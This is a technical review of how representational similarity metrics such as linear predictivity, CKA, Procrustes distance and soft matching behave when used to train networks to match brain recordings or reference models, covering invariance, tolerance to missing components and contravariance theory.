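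Much of the distrust of permissive metrics comes from a dispute about grid cells. These neurons, in the entorhinal cortex of mammals, fire when the animal reaches points that form a hexagonal lattice across its surroundings. Several research groups reported that similar units appear in networks that learn path integration, the task of tracking one's position by adding up one's movements. One group used linear regression on the activity of such networks to accurately predict recordings from the entorhinal cortex of mice, and concluded that the networks were excellent models of the area.

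Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) dispute this in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*. They trained more than 11,000 recurrent networks on path integration. Most learned the task, but few developed anything like grid cells. Lattices appeared only with a training target that earlier researchers had constructed to produce them, and that target didn't make the networks better at path integration. It also gave every lattice in a network the same spacing, whereas real grid cells come in several groups with different spacings. The regression score was high even though the networks lacked this basic property of the circuit.

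Their explanation is that regression rewards variety. They measure variety by effective dimensionality, also called the participation ratio:

D = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

Here λᵢ is the variance of the network's activity along its i-th principal component. Principal components are perpendicular directions of activity, ordered by how much variance each one carries. If ten components share the variance equally, D is 10, and if one component dominates, D is close to 1. In the entorhinal data, the regression score rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of D. Two other laboratories found the same relationship, one in the visual cortex of macaques and the other in human brain scans during listening. A network with more varied activity gives the regression more patterns to combine, and a weighted sum of many patterns can match a recording even if the network works quite differently from the brain.

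This is the background to *Maximizing Neural Regression Scores May Not Identify Good Models of the Brain*, in which Schaeffer and five colleagues invoke Goodhart's law against linear predictivity without endorsing any particular replacement. A companion version, *Does Maximizing Neural Regression Scores Teach Us About The Brain?*, argues for a more pluralistic approach. Experiments on control provide related evidence. In *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026) report that networks can predict neurons' responses to natural images very accurately and still differ dramatically in how well they generate images that drive those neurons.

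*Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) proposes that a model should resemble brains as closely as brains resemble each other. It rejects the Goodhart charge, pointing out that scores on brain benchmarks have levelled off or even fallen, which one wouldn't expect if researchers were exploiting the metric. Studies that used both regression and RSA have mostly reached similar conclusions with each. Effective dimensionality (D) doesn't fully explain the scores, since one simple recurrent network has a low D and still predicts entorhinal recordings well.

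These are good replies to the claim that neuroscientists have overfitted by choosing among models, but they are weaker as a defense of linear predictivity as a training target. Gradient descent optimizes a score much more strongly than choosing among a few dozen published networks does, so a metric that works for comparing models could still fail when networks are trained on it.

### The argument for matching single units

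Khosla and Williams think that a metric should be sensitive to the tuning of individual units (which stimuli each unit responds to). Their simplest illustration uses AlexNet, an early image classifier. Many of the 64 filters in its first layer detect edges at a particular angle, much as neurons in the primary visual cortex do. When Khosla and Williams applied a random rotation to the filters, the edge detectors almost disappeared. CKA and Procrustes distance score the two sets of filters as identical, because rotating the filters only rotates the layer's activity before the nonlinearity. A network could therefore match AlexNet's first layer perfectly on either metric without having any clear edge detectors.

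This would be unimportant if the axes of a layer were arbitrary, so Khosla and Williams tested whether they are. They trained pairs of image classifiers from different random starting weights and measured the mean matched correlation between their units. They then gradually rotated one network's activity towards a random orientation. The correlation fell steadily as the rotation increased, in both early and late layers. The same happened when the two networks had different architectures or had learned from different sets of images. If the axes were arbitrary, the rotation would have made no systematic difference.

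The result suggests that these networks have privileged axes, defined by single units, meaning that unit tuning recurs across networks more than it would after an arbitrary rotation. Khosla and Williams suggest that nonlinearities such as ReLU are responsible, because they act on each unit separately and so affect the units' axes differently from other directions. If unit tuning is part of what networks share, a loss that ignores rotation does not train a network to acquire it.

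The axes matched better than chance, but they were far from identical. A loss that is minimized only when units match perfectly therefore requires more similarity than two independently trained networks have with each other.

### Exact invariance: counting the perfect scorers

A metric can leave room for gaming by giving a perfect score to representations that differ from the reference, or a nearly perfect score to representations that have lost much of its structure. The first weakness depends only on the metric's invariance class, so one can measure it by counting.

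Suppose the trained network and the reference representation Y each have 100 units, and the reference's units are linearly independent over the stimuli. A representation scores perfectly on linear predictivity exactly when it equals YA for some invertible 100 × 100 matrix A. The 10,000 entries of A can vary freely, except for the rare combinations that make A non-invertible.

A representation scores perfectly on CKA and NBS exactly when it has the form aYQ, where a is a positive number and Q is a rotation or reflection. Q also has 10,000 entries, but each of its 100 columns must have length 1, and each of the 4,950 pairs of columns must be perpendicular. That leaves 10,000 − 100 − 4,950 = 4,950 free parameters, and the scale a adds one more.

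The soft matching distance allows only reorderings of the units. There are about 10 to the power of 158 of these, but a network can't move continuously from one to another while keeping a perfect score, so the number of free parameters is zero. Mean matched correlation also ignores the positive scale of each unit, which adds one free parameter per unit, or 100 in total.

Each free parameter in a similarity metric gives the task loss a way to change a network that scores perfectly without lowering its score. Under linear predictivity, the task loss can stretch the network's activity along some directions and shrink it along others almost without limit. Under CKA, it can rotate the activity until no unit resembles any unit of the reference. Under the soft matching distance, any small change to a perfect match lowers the score.

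The count assumes that there are many more stimuli than units. Training usually computes the loss on small batches. With 64 images and 100 units, an unpenalized regression can fit almost anything, so nearly every network would score 1, including one with random weights. The regression then needs a ridge penalty or a test on separate stimuli.

One-way regression also lets the predicting network contain any number of units that the prediction doesn't need. Suppose the trained network has 150 units and 100 of them are enough to reconstruct the reference. The other 50 can respond to the stimuli in any way, so with 1,000 stimuli, the score leaves 50,000 responses unconstrained. CKA and Procrustes distance would penalize the extra units if their activity were large.

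Regression in both directions would also detect them. *Bidirectional representational alignment between biological and artificial neural networks* (2026) predicts each recorded neuron from the model's units, then each of the model's units from the neurons, and averages the scores within each direction. It calls the best-predicted fifth of the model's units "common" and the worst-predicted fifth "unique". A loss that used both directions would discourage unique units, but the 10,000 free parameters would remain, because regression in either direction can undo an invertible map.

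The number of free parameters measures how much a perfect score leaves undetermined, but not whether any of that freedom is harmful. If a designer cares only about what a linear readout can extract, they can accept all 10,000 free parameters.

### Tolerance: what a network can lose just below a perfect score

Alignment losses rarely reach their minimum, so it also matters how much of the reference a network can miss while still scoring well. Cloos and colleagues calculated how far each score falls when noise replaces one principal component of a representation.

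Any centered representation is a sum of its principal components:

Y = Σ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

Here uᵢ is the component's pattern of responses over the stimuli, and vᵢ is its direction among the units. Both have length 1. The number σᵢ is the component's size, and its square, λᵢ, is proportional to its variance. To make the damaged copy X, replace the pattern uₖ with random noise of the same length and leave everything else alone. If there are many stimuli, the noise is almost uncorrelated with all the original patterns. The overlap between the two representations then comes only from the surviving components:

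XᵀY ≈ Σ λᵢ vᵢ vᵢᵀ, summed over every i except k

The singular values of this matrix are the variances λᵢ of the surviving components. CKA squares them before adding them up, and NBS adds them up as they are. The denominators are the sums that an undamaged copy would give, so

CKA ≈ 1 − λₖ² / Σ λᵢ²

NBS ≈ 1 − λₖ / Σ λᵢ

Removing a component therefore lowers CKA in proportion to the square of the component's variance, and lowers NBS in proportion to the variance itself. Cloos and colleagues removed components one at a time from monkey recordings, and the scores closely followed both formulas.

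CKA can fall much less than NBS when a network lacks the reference's small components. Suppose a reference has 100 units, and its first principal component has a variance of 99 while the other 99 components have a variance of 1 each. Replacing one of the small components with noise lowers NBS by 1/198, or about 0.005, but lowers CKA by only 1/9,900, or about 0.0001, which is fifty times less. If noise replaces all 99 small components, which together hold half of the total variance, NBS falls to 0.50, but CKA is still 0.99, which most readers would take as a near-perfect match.

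The angular version of Procrustes is even more sensitive. Converting NBS to an angle magnifies small departures from 1, so removing one small component lowers the angular Procrustes score by about 0.064, and removing all 99 lowers it to 0.33. Training on the angle therefore gives a larger gradient than training on NBS when the network is already close to its target.

The same weighting appears in brain-imaging data on scene perception. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) found that CKA gave a high-level visual area higher alignment scores than RSA did, and gave early visual cortex lower ones. It attributes this to CKA's emphasis on a few dominant components, since activity in early visual cortex is spread over many smaller ones. The two metrics still correlated at 0.91 across brain areas, so the weighting had little effect on the overall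 pattern.

### Optimizing noise towards brain recordings

Cloos and colleagues also tested what happens when an optimizer maximizes a similarity score directly. They used recordings from five experiments on monkeys, covering the prefrontal cortex, the frontal eye field (an area that helps control eye movements), the motor cortex, the inferior temporal cortex and early visual areas. For each recording, they generated a table of random numbers of the same shape. They then adjusted the numbers by gradient descent to maximize one similarity score between the table and the recording, and stopped when the score was close to 1.

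As the score rose, they tested whether a linear classifier could decode information about the experiment from the artificial data. In two of the experiments, for example, the monkey saw colored moving dots and had to attend to either their color or their motion, and the classifier had to identify which.

For the frontal eye field, data optimized for CKA or for unpenalized linear regression reached scores near 1 without ever encoding the information the classifier tested for as well as the real recordings did. Cross-validated ridge regression had the same problem at some penalty strengths. For the prefrontal recordings, the score at which the classifier could extract 90 percent of the information ranged from less than 0.5 to almost 1, depending on the metric.

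Overfitting is part of the problem with regression. The frontal eye field data had 462 rows and 278 columns. Random data of that shape should explain about 60 percent of the recording's variance before any optimization, because 278 random columns span about 60 percent of the available dimensions. CKA's problem is how it weights principal components. Cloos and colleagues found that, for every metric, the artificial data captured the recordings' largest principal component first. The smaller ones followed at moderate scores with angular Procrustes, but with CKA many of them appeared only when the score was already close to its maximum.

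Two further tests support this explanation. When Cloos and colleagues used a simple reference with two components of equal variance, the metrics captured both at about the same rate, and the gap opened only as they shrank the second component. When they replaced the brain recordings with random data that had the same variance along each component, the components appeared at almost the same scores as before. The order of learning therefore depends mainly on how variance is distributed in the reference, and hardly at all on what the neurons encode.

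But no single score on the stricter metric is good enough for every dataset. An angular Procrustes score of 0.5 was enough for the prefrontal recordings, while a score above 0.8 was necessary for the frontal eye field recordings. In some cases the optimized data encoded the task better than the recordings did. Cloos and colleagues suspected that optimization had removed noise from the data, but deleting the low-variance components from the recordings didn't reproduce the effect, which they left unexplained.

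Cloos and colleagues also jointly optimized two scores at a time to compare angular Procrustes with CKA and with regression. For the frontal eye field, a high angular Procrustes score always came with a high CKA score, but a high CKA score could come with a much lower Procrustes score. Unpenalized linear regression showed the same pattern. When the angular Procrustes score was 0.9, the regression score was always above 0.9, but when the regression score was 0.9, the Procrustes score could vary widely.

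Theory gives a reason to expect this asymmetry. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey and Lipshutz, 2024) shows that Procrustes distance puts an upper limit on how far apart the best linear readouts from two representations can be. CKA measures how well those readouts agree on average over a range of decoding tasks, so it can be high even if the readouts for a few tasks don't agree at all.

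All of these results come from tables of numbers whose entries the optimizer could change one at a time. A real network can't set its response to each stimulus independently, and it usually also has to perform a task. The experiments show which representations can score well, but not whether ordinary training would produce them.

### When a high CKA does guarantee a small Procrustes error

*Contravariance Theory* proves that if CKA is close enough to 1, the Procrustes error must be small. This seems to contradict the finding that a high CKA doesn't imply a high Procrustes score.

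The proof has two steps. A CKA near 1 means that the two Gram matrices are nearly equal once they have the same norm. A standard result, the Powers–Størmer inequality, then turns a small difference between Gram matrices into a small difference between the representations after the best rotation. Let c be the CKA, let D be the reference's effective dimensionality, and let r be the rank of the difference between the two Gram matrices, which can't exceed the total number of units in the two networks. As a fraction of the reference's total squared activity, the bound is

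squared Procrustes error ≤ √(2r(1 − c) / D)

The bound guarantees a small error only when CKA is very close to 1. In the 100-unit example, the network that had lost 99 components had a CKA of 0.99. D is 3.96 and r is 198, so the bound is exactly 1. The actual error is also exactly 1, the same as for a network that never responds to anything. To guarantee an error below 10 percent for this reference, CKA would have to be at least 0.9999.

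The two results are therefore compatible. The theorem shows that the guarantee weakens gradually as CKA falls below 1, but for references with a few dominant components, it can disappear at scores that people would call excellent. The guarantee is stronger if no component has very small variance, because the squared error then shrinks in proportion to 1 − c rather than √(1 − c).

An optimizer that could drive CKA all the way to 1 would eventually recover everything, but the alignment loss competes with the task loss. Suppose the weight λ on the alignment loss is 10 and encoding one of the small components would raise the task loss by 0.01. Under NBS, recovering that component lowers the weighted alignment loss by about 0.05, which more than offsets the increase in task loss. Under CKA, it lowers the weighted alignment loss by only about 0.001, so training would leave the component out however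 long it ran. Raising λ fifty-fold would make the component worth encoding under CKA, but the alignment loss from the large component would then dominate the task loss.

### Invariance class alone does not determine permissiveness

These results make it harder to argue for strict metrics on the basis of invariance. CKA and NBS are invariant to the same transformations, yet it is much easier to score well on CKA with an impoverished copy of the reference.

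The table gives both measures for the 100-unit example. The matched correlation row assumes that each unit gets half of its variance from the large component. The last row gives NBS after full whitening of both representations.

| Metric | Free parameters among perfect scorers | Score after 99 small components become noise |
|---|---|---|
| Linear predictivity (R², no penalty) | 10,000 | 0.50 |
| CKA | 4,951 | 0.99 |
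| NBS | 4,951 | 0.50 |
| Angular Procrustes score | 4,951 | 0.33 |
| Mean matched correlation | 100 | 0.50 |
| NBS after full whitening | 10,000 | 0.01 |

The metrics rank differently in the two columns. Linear predictivity has about twice as many free parameters as CKA, but it is much more sensitive to the missing components, which CKA barely detects. Matching single units removes nearly all the free parameters, but it is no better than NBS at detecting the loss. Whitening makes the metric extremely sensitive to lost components, but also makes it invariant to every invertible linear map and gives a component that is mostly measurement noise the same weight as one that carries the signal.

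The case for strictness still holds, but it has to be more specific. A designer who cares about the tuning of single units needs a metric that changes under rotation, which rules out both CKA and Procrustes. A designer who cares about small components mainly needs a metric that doesn't square the variances, so Procrustes is a better choice than CKA. Even Procrustes weights a component by its variance, which may have little to do with its importance. If only a component with half a percent of the variance encodes what the monkey is attending to, losing that component lowers NBS by half a percent.

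## The case for looser metrics: strict ones penalise harmless differences

A stricter metric is more likely to penalize representations that differ from the reference only in ways that don't matter. A layer's activity can change a great deal while the network still computes the same function, and two healthy brains of the same species don't match neuron for neuron. An alignment loss that penalizes such differences pushes the trained network to copy incidental features of the reference, which may make it worse at its task.

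### How the next layer undoes a rotation

A layer affects the rest of a simple feedforward network only through the weights of the next layer. If h is the row of activity that one stimulus evokes and W is the matrix of the next layer's weights, the next layer receives hW. Now rotate the activity, so that h becomes hQ, and change the weights from W to QᵀW. The next layer receives

(hQ)(QᵀW) = h(QQᵀ)W = hW

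because QQᵀ = I for any rotation or reflection. The network's output is the same as before for every stimulus.

In the four-stimulus reference Y used earlier, the first stimulus evokes the activity (2, 1). If a unit in the next layer has weights (1, 1), its input is 3. Rotating both by 45 degrees changes the activity to (0.71, 2.12) and the weights to (0, 1.41), and the input is still 3. The input is also unchanged for the other three stimuli. But a loss that compares the two networks unit by unit, ‖YQ − Y‖², rises from 0 to 11.7. A layer that never responded to any stimulus would score 20, so this loss penalises the rotation more than half as much as a complete absence of activity.

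Han (2026), in *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes*, turns this into a general argument against matching networks unit by unit. For a trained network X and a reference Y of the same width, the loss ‖XQ − Y‖² is ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² minus twice the overlap between XQ and Y, as for Procrustes distance. Depending on Q, the overlap ranges from −nuc(XᵀY) to nuc(XᵀY), where nuc is again the sum of the singular values. The lowest possible loss is therefore the squared Procrustes distance, and the highest is 4 nuc(XᵀY) more. Networks that compute the same function can get very different losses only because they use different axes.

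Han measured the effect in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model from Alibaba. He gradually rotated the activity of its twelfth layer, which has 896 units, towards a random orientation. The squared difference from the original, per input, was about 11,000 a tenth of the way through, 250,000 halfway and 700,000 at the end, while the CKA loss stayed at zero. On average, a random rotation produces a squared difference of twice the layer's total squared activity, so the fully rotated copy scored about twice as badly as a layer that output only zeros would have. Han computed only the losses here, so the claim that the model's function can survive the rotation rests on the algebra.

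This argument counts mainly against soft matching, which is designed to detect rotations. But the cancellation works for any invertible matrix A, since (hA)(A⁻¹W) = hW, so the argument also counts against CKA and Procrustes distance, which penalize stretching. Of the five metrics, only linear predictivity penalizes neither change. Han acknowledges this, and restricts the argument to rotation and overall scaling because CKA ignores those changes. Anyone who applies the argument only to rot, rather than stretching, needs a further reason, such as Kornblith and colleagues' point that stretching affects how a network trains.

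### Networks joined by a linear map

The algebra shows that harmless differences are possible, but not that training produces them. Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, tested whether it does by stitching together two image classifiers that had the same architecture but were trained from different random starting weights. They ran the first classifier up to a chosen layer, passed its activity through an affine map (a linear map plus a constant), and fed the result into the later layers of the second. They trained only this map.

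The stitched networks built from ResNet-20, a small image classifier, came close to the second network's accuracy at most layers. The worst result, from stitching after the first layer, was still 80 percent of that accuracy. When Csiszárik and colleagues fitted the map directly to the two sets of activity, a rotation did as well as an unrestricted linear map in later layers.

When the researchers fitted the map directly and removed connections by forcing entries to zero, accuracy fell drastically at around 80 to 90 percent zeros. A one-to-one pairing of units in a 64-unit layer would have more than 98 percent zeros. Accuracy declined less steeply when the map was trained on the task, so there is some correspondence between individual units, but pairing units misses much of what the two networks share.

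Even CKA can penalize a difference that has no effect on accuracy. In another experiment, Csiszárik and colleagues stitched a trained network to itself with a map that initially changed nothing. They then trained the map to lower the CKA between the original and transformed activity while keeping the network's outputs the same. CKA fell below 0.7, and accuracy hardly changed. For comparison, the average CKA between separately trained ResNets was 0.92 after stitching. The later layers were frozen, so they couldn't compensate for the change. Presumably much of the change was in directions those layers barely use.

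### Which rotations a network can actually make

An important objection is that an ordinary ReLU layer can't output most rotated copies of its own activity, even though the next layer could undo the rotation. ReLU outputs are never negative, and rotating them usually makes some entries negative. Han also demonstrates the cancellation in a small ReLU network, where it is exact to about 14 decimal places, but applies the rotation after the ReLU, which is equivalent to adding a linear layer to the network.

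Rotating the activity before the ReLU doesn't help either, because later weights can then undo only the reorderings and positive rescalings of units that Godfrey and colleagues identified. Geometrically, these changes send the positive half of each unit's axis onto the positive half of some unit's axis. *Relative Representations* (2024) notes that the corresponding changes for GELU and sigmoid, two other common activation functions, are also reorderings combined with rescalings of single units.

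Klabunde and colleagues point out that one can restrict Procrustes alignment to the linear changes that ReLU permits, provided each unit's activity is first normalized. Mean matched correlation, the version of soft matching that compares units by correlation, also ignores these changes and penalizes all other linear ones. CKA suits a ReLU layer less well, because it ignores rotations that the layer can't make and penalizes rescalings of individual units that the next layer could easily undo.

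The argument for ignoring rotation is much stronger for a transformer's residual stream, the running total of activity that each block reads from and adds to, because no activation function acts on its units one by one. One can rotate the stream by rotating everything the network writes to it and applying the reverse rotation to all the weights that read from it.

The main obstacle is normalization. Before a block reads the stream, many transformers divide the activity by its overall size and then multiply each unit by a learned number, its gain. The division doesn't interfere with rotation, but the gains do, because a rotation mixes units with different gains. Han notes that if the gains stay fixed, the cancellation is exact only for a smaller set of changes, such as flipping signs or rotating units with equal gains. For other rotations, the error depends on how much the gains vary. But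 one can multiply the gains into the weights that follow, then set every gain to 1, without changing what the network computes. Every rotation of the stream then cancels exactly, so gains are a much weaker obstacle than ReLU.

### How one animal maps to another

The cancellation argument is hard to apply to brains because no one can measure all the connections from one area to another. In *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025) propose an empirical standard instead. A metric for comparing models with brains should allow all the mappings needed to match one animal's responses to another's, and no others. A stricter metric would score one animal's brain as a poor match for another's. Exact one-to-one matching is too strict by this standard, since the estimated number of neurons in the human neocortex varies between people by up to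 a factor of two.

They define the inter-animal transform class as the strictest set of functions that maps responses between subjects as accurately as possible. One set is stricter than another if it is a proper subset of it, as one-to-one pairings are of linear maps. Searching through every possible set isn't practical, so Thobani and colleagues compared several existing methods on two criteria. The first is how accurately a method predicts one subject's responses from the same brain area in another. The second is specificity, or how well it separates that area from others, which they measured with a silhouette score:

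s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the average dissimilarity between one subject's responses and those from the same area in other subjects, and b is the average dissimilarity to responses from other areas. A score s near 1 means the areas are clearly distinct. Suppose a metric gives a = 0.3 and b = 0.6, so s is 0.5. If a stricter metric gives a = 0.8 and b = 0.9, both averages are higher, but s falls to 0.11. The stricter metric is worse at identifying areas because it rates the same area in different subjects as almost as dissimilar as different areas.

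Thobani and colleagues found this pattern in a simulated population, in mice and in people. The simulated subjects were copies of AlexNet trained from different random seeds, with added noise and softplus, a smoother version of ReLU. The researchers used responses to 10,000 images to map one copy to another. Soft matching predicted responses less accurately than ridge regression and had lower specificity. It even gave layers 2 and 3 a lower similarity score than layers 2 and 4.

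Ridge regression itself did only moderately well, because the activation function, a softplus, made the copies' responses less linearly related. The responses were almost linearly related at the input to each softplus and less so at its output, a pattern Thobani and colleagues call "zippering". They built a mapping that inverts the softplus, applies a fitted linear map, and then applies the softplus again. This mapping predicted responses much better than ridge regression and was also more specific. A more flexible mapping, a seven-layer network fitted to a million responses, predicted only slightly better and was less specific.

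The mouse data came from 31 animals, with recordings from six brain areas as the mice watched 118 visual stimuli. Soft matching was again the least accurate, ridge regression was much better, and an approximate version of the zippering map was best. The human data were brain scans of seven visual areas, taken while people viewed 1,000 photographs. Ridge regression had the highest accuracy and specificity on these data, and even linear maps with a penalty favouring few connections did worse.

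The animal recordings put soft matching at some disadvantage. Electrodes pick up a small fraction of an area's neurons, so a neuron's closest counterpart in another mouse may be missing from the data. Missing neurons don't explain the simulated result, because the researchers could record every unit at the center of the image in each layer. But as they acknowledge, networks that differ only in their random seeds may not vary in the way that animals do.

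Ridge regression and zippering are also just the best of the few methods Thobani and colleagues tried. A stricter set of mappings might predict equally well, and they expect that one does, partly because of the evidence for privileged axes. They propose, but haven't yet built, a hybrid that would mix units only within certain subspaces, making it stricter than the full zippering map and looser than soft matching.

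Using animals to set the standard has a deeper problem, because a mapping flexible enough to accept every real brain may also accept things that work quite differently from a brain. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) compared 47 vision models with scans of ten people watching short videos. In almost every visual area, the best models scored at least as high on linear predictivity as another person's brain did.

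Höfling and colleagues then measured, mainly with RSA, how similar each area was to all the others. For example, they compared one person's primary visual cortex with each of another person's visual areas. These patterns of similarity were very consistent between people, but every model fell short of that consistency. Passing the animal-to-animal test on one area at a time is therefore weak evidence that a model is organized like a brain, though the test can still be used to rule out metrics that are too strict.

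### Partial soft matching

Soft matching can be loosened without ignoring rotation. The original method requires every unit to be matched, including broken recording channels, pure noise, and units that only one of the two networks has. *Partial Soft-Matching Distance for Neural Representational Comparison with Partial Unit Correspondence* (Kapoor, Williams and Khosla, 2026) drops this requirement.

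In the partial version, the required row and column sums of the matching table P, 1/n and 1/m, become upper limits, and the whole table must sum to a chosen fraction s:

Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ ≤ 1/n,  Σᵢ Pᵢⱼ ≤ 1/m,  Σ Pᵢⱼ = s

At s = 1, this is the original method. At s = 0.8, the best table leaves out the hardest-to-match fifth of each network's total weight.

Kapoor and colleagues choose s by computing the cost of the best matching for many values of s and plotting it against the unmatched fraction. They pick the point where the curve bends most sharply, because beyond it the method has to force poor matches. They simulated one network with 120 units and another with 190, where 100 units in each carried a shared signal and the rest were noise. The rule gave an s of about 0.47, and the method discarded the noise units.

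Another simulation shows how the original soft matching method can rank the wrong model higher. The reference had 100 units. Model A had counterparts for all 100, plus 60 noise units. Model B had 100 units, but only 80 matched units in the reference. Soft matching scored A at 0.339 and B at 0.415, ranking B higher even though it lacked counterparts for a fifth of the reference's units. Partial soft matching reversed the ranking, scoring A at 0.715 and B at 0.645.

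The benefits were more mixed in real brain scans. Kapoor and colleagues combined the voxels of two visual areas, matched them between two people, and measured precision as the fraction of matched voxels that belonged to corresponding areas. Partial soft matching was more precise than the original for all 15 pairs of areas. In the best cases, precision rose from 0.881 to 0.971 with 71 percent of the voxels included, and from 0.833 to 0.971 with 42 percent. In most of the others, it rose by about 0.01 or less. Removing voxels whose responses weren't reliable across repeated viewings was more precise than partial matching for 8 of the 15 pairs.

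Partial soft matching still penalises rotation. When Kapoor and colleagues rotated one of two separately trained image classifiers, the score fell at every value of s they tried. The method therefore handles units without partners, but it doesn't address the argument that the next layer can undo a rotation. It also no longer satisfies the triangle inequality, and the rule for choosing s can fail when the curve has no clear bend.

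Using this metric as a training target would create a new way to score well. If the networks have equal numbers of units and s is 0.5, the trained network can get a perfect score by copying half of the reference's units, whatever its other units do. That may be acceptable if half of the reference is noise, but the designer would have to know this before training.

### A near-perfect CKA in a broken language model

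Han's paper also contains the clearest warning about loose metrics. He damaged a copy of Qwen2.5-0.5B by replacing some of its middle layers with random weights, then tried to repair it by training it to match the original. In one version, the only training signal was the CKA between corresponding layers, with no labels or outputs from the original model.

With 40 percent of the middle layers damaged, the repair raised average CKA from about 0.90 to 0.998 on new text from the same domain. But the repaired model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts text, was still 742 times that of the original model, and the two models agreed on the most likely next token only 2 percent of the time. Across different amounts of damage, CKA reached 0.99 or more while perplexity was 100 to 10,000 times worse. When Han also trained the model to match the original's next-token probabilities, perplexity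 fell to 1.01 times the original and agreement rose to 98 percent.

In a harder test, he replaced every layer between the input and output with random weights. Training on CKA alone raised CKA to 0.999 but left perplexity about 3 million times worse than the original. Training on the outputs alone brought perplexity to 1.02 times the original, even though CKA was only 0.894.

This comparison exaggerates the difference between matching representations and matching outputs. The CKA loss used only the activity at the last token of each text, while the output loss used every token. When Han restricted the output loss to the last token, perplexity was still more than 700 times the original. Much of the failure may therefore come from training on too few positions.

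Han attributes the failure to rotation, but missing components could also explain it. CKA can be close to 1 even when a network lacks many of the reference's small components, which a language model may need. Han replies that a second loss, based on normalized Gram matrices, is just as insensitive to rotation. But that loss equals 2(1 − CKA), so using it doesn't test whether the problem is specific to CKA. A more informative test would rotate the repaired model's last layer to match the original's as closely as possible, then apply the original output weights. If perplexity recovered, rotation would be the cause; otherwise, the model would be missing information. Han also trained a damaged model to match the original unit by unit, but reports only its CKA, not its perplexity.

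Even so, a perfect CKA can't guarantee a working model, because a score on one layer depends only on that layer's activity and not on the weights applied to it. A rotation is harmless only if those weights rotate too. In Han's experiment, the output weights were still fitted to the original axes, and nothing in a CKA loss favours those axes. Csiszárik and colleagues reject CKA for fitting stitching maps for the same reason, since the later layers can't use most of the rotated versions that CKA scores equally. In a related result, Sweeney (2026) proves in *The Geometry of Updates* that two tasks can produce identical representations and still change the output weights in completely unrelated directions during training.

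Larger models provide some evidence that the output weights matter. Qwen2.5-7B has separate input and output weights. When Han repaired it using its outputs but kept the output weights frozen, perplexity was 2.3 times the original. Training those weights too reduced this to 1.2 times.

An even looser metric doesn't solve the problem. Han trained an undamaged Qwen2.5-0.5B so that a learned linear map could predict the activity of the larger Qwen2.5-1.5B from the smaller model's activity, which is in effect a linear predictivity loss. With no other training signal, the smaller model's perplexity rose from 21 to more than a million in all three runs.

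The usual training avoids this kind of collapse because the task loss also trains the later layers, which use this layer's output. When Han combined CKA with the output loss on the fully randomized model, CKA reached 0.992 and perplexity was only 1.07 times the original. Ignoring rotation is therefore reasonable when a task loss can adjust the later layers. If those layers are frozen and the alignment loss is the only training signal, rotation is no longer harmless, and the loss has to penalize it.

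## The case that hard tasks make the choice of metric matter less

The arguments for strict and for loose metrics both assume that two networks can score as similar on a loose metric but not on a strict one. A third view is that this rarely happens once the networks have learned a hard enough task. Many different networks can tell a circle from a square on a gray background, but far fewer can sort photographs into a thousand categories, so any two that can are more likely to work in the same way. Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins call this the contravariance principle, because the number of solutions falls as the task gets harder.

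Cao and Yamins stated the principle informally. *Contravariance Theory*, which Yamins wrote with Aran Nayebi, turns it into theorems. The paper concludes that efficient networks that match loosely on a hard task must also match unit by unit, which makes the search for the right metric "a bit moot". It also cites an experiment on recurrent networks in which harder tasks made the learned dynamics more similar across random seeds, even though the weights became more different.

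### Weak and strong alignment

The theorems concern networks in which each layer works in two steps. For each unit, the layer first computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's activity and adds a constant. These values are the preactivations, z. The layer then applies an activation function, such as ReLU, to each preactivation separately.

Networks A and B are weakly aligned at a layer if an affine map E turns A's preactivations into B's for every input x in the task:

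z_B(x) = E(z_A(x))

E must be injective, meaning it never maps two different patterns of activity to the same one. Weak alignment therefore requires more than an R² of 1 when predicting the reference from the trained network, because a regression can leave out spare units in the trained network, which an injective map can't do.

The networks are strongly aligned if each unit j in A has its own counterpart i in B that differs only in scale:

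z_B,i = α z_A,j

For ReLU networks, α can be any number except zero. For softplus, it must be 1.

This definition is more forgiving than soft matching. It allows a negative α, so a unit and its sign-flipped copy count as a match, although their correlation is −1. It also counts duplicates only once, so if A has one copy of a unit and B has four, the networks can be strongly aligned and still score below the maximum on soft matching. Proving strong alignment therefore does not prove a high soft matching score.

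Duplicates can also lower CKA and RSA scores. *Contravariance Theory* therefore proposes several ways to remove the redundant part before comparing the tables, and proves that the remaining core follows the theory. So the claim that the choice of metric hardly matters applies to linear predictivity and one kind of unit matching, but to CKA and RSA only after this correction.

### Why an affine map can't erase a kink

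Suppose a layer of network A has two units, z₁ and z₂, and network B has the same pair rotated by 45 degrees, (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₂ − z₁)/√2. The networks are weakly aligned at this layer, but no unit in one is a rescaled copy of a unit in the other.

ReLU creates a kink, or sudden change of slope, where a unit's preactivation crosses zero. The next layer of A computes weighted sums of the two ReLU outputs, so its preactivations can have kinks only along the lines z₁ = 0 and z₂ = 0. In B, the kinks are along z₁ + z₂ = 0 and z₁ = z₂. An affine map from A's next layer to B's takes further weighted sums, which can't create kinks along new lines. No affine map can therefore produce B's preactivations from A's, so the two networks can't be weakly aligned at the next layer.

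So if two networks are weakly aligned at both layers, their kinks must be in the same places. If two units are related by an affine map and cross zero in the same places, they can differ only in scale, so the units match. Softplus has no kinks, but a similar proof works using its curvature.

The argument works only if each unit's nonlinearity has an effect. *Contravariance Theory* calls a ReLU unit "used" if its preactivation is positive for some of the task's inputs and negative for others, and at least one of its outgoing weights isn't zero. If a unit's preactivation is positive for every input, ReLU never changes it, so the unit creates no kink to compare.

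### The exact theorem

The theorem states that if A and B are weakly aligned at two adjacent layers, every used unit in the earlier layer of A exactly matches a different unit in B. Difficulty comes in through a number m(ε). This is the smallest number of used units in that layer with which any network of the same architecture can bring its loss down to ε. If A reaches that loss, it must have at least m(ε) used units. With d units in the layer altogether,

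aligned fraction ≥ m(ε) / d

If a task requires a layer to use 384 of its 512 units, at least 384/512 = 0.75 of the units have an exact partner. The other 128 may or may not have one.

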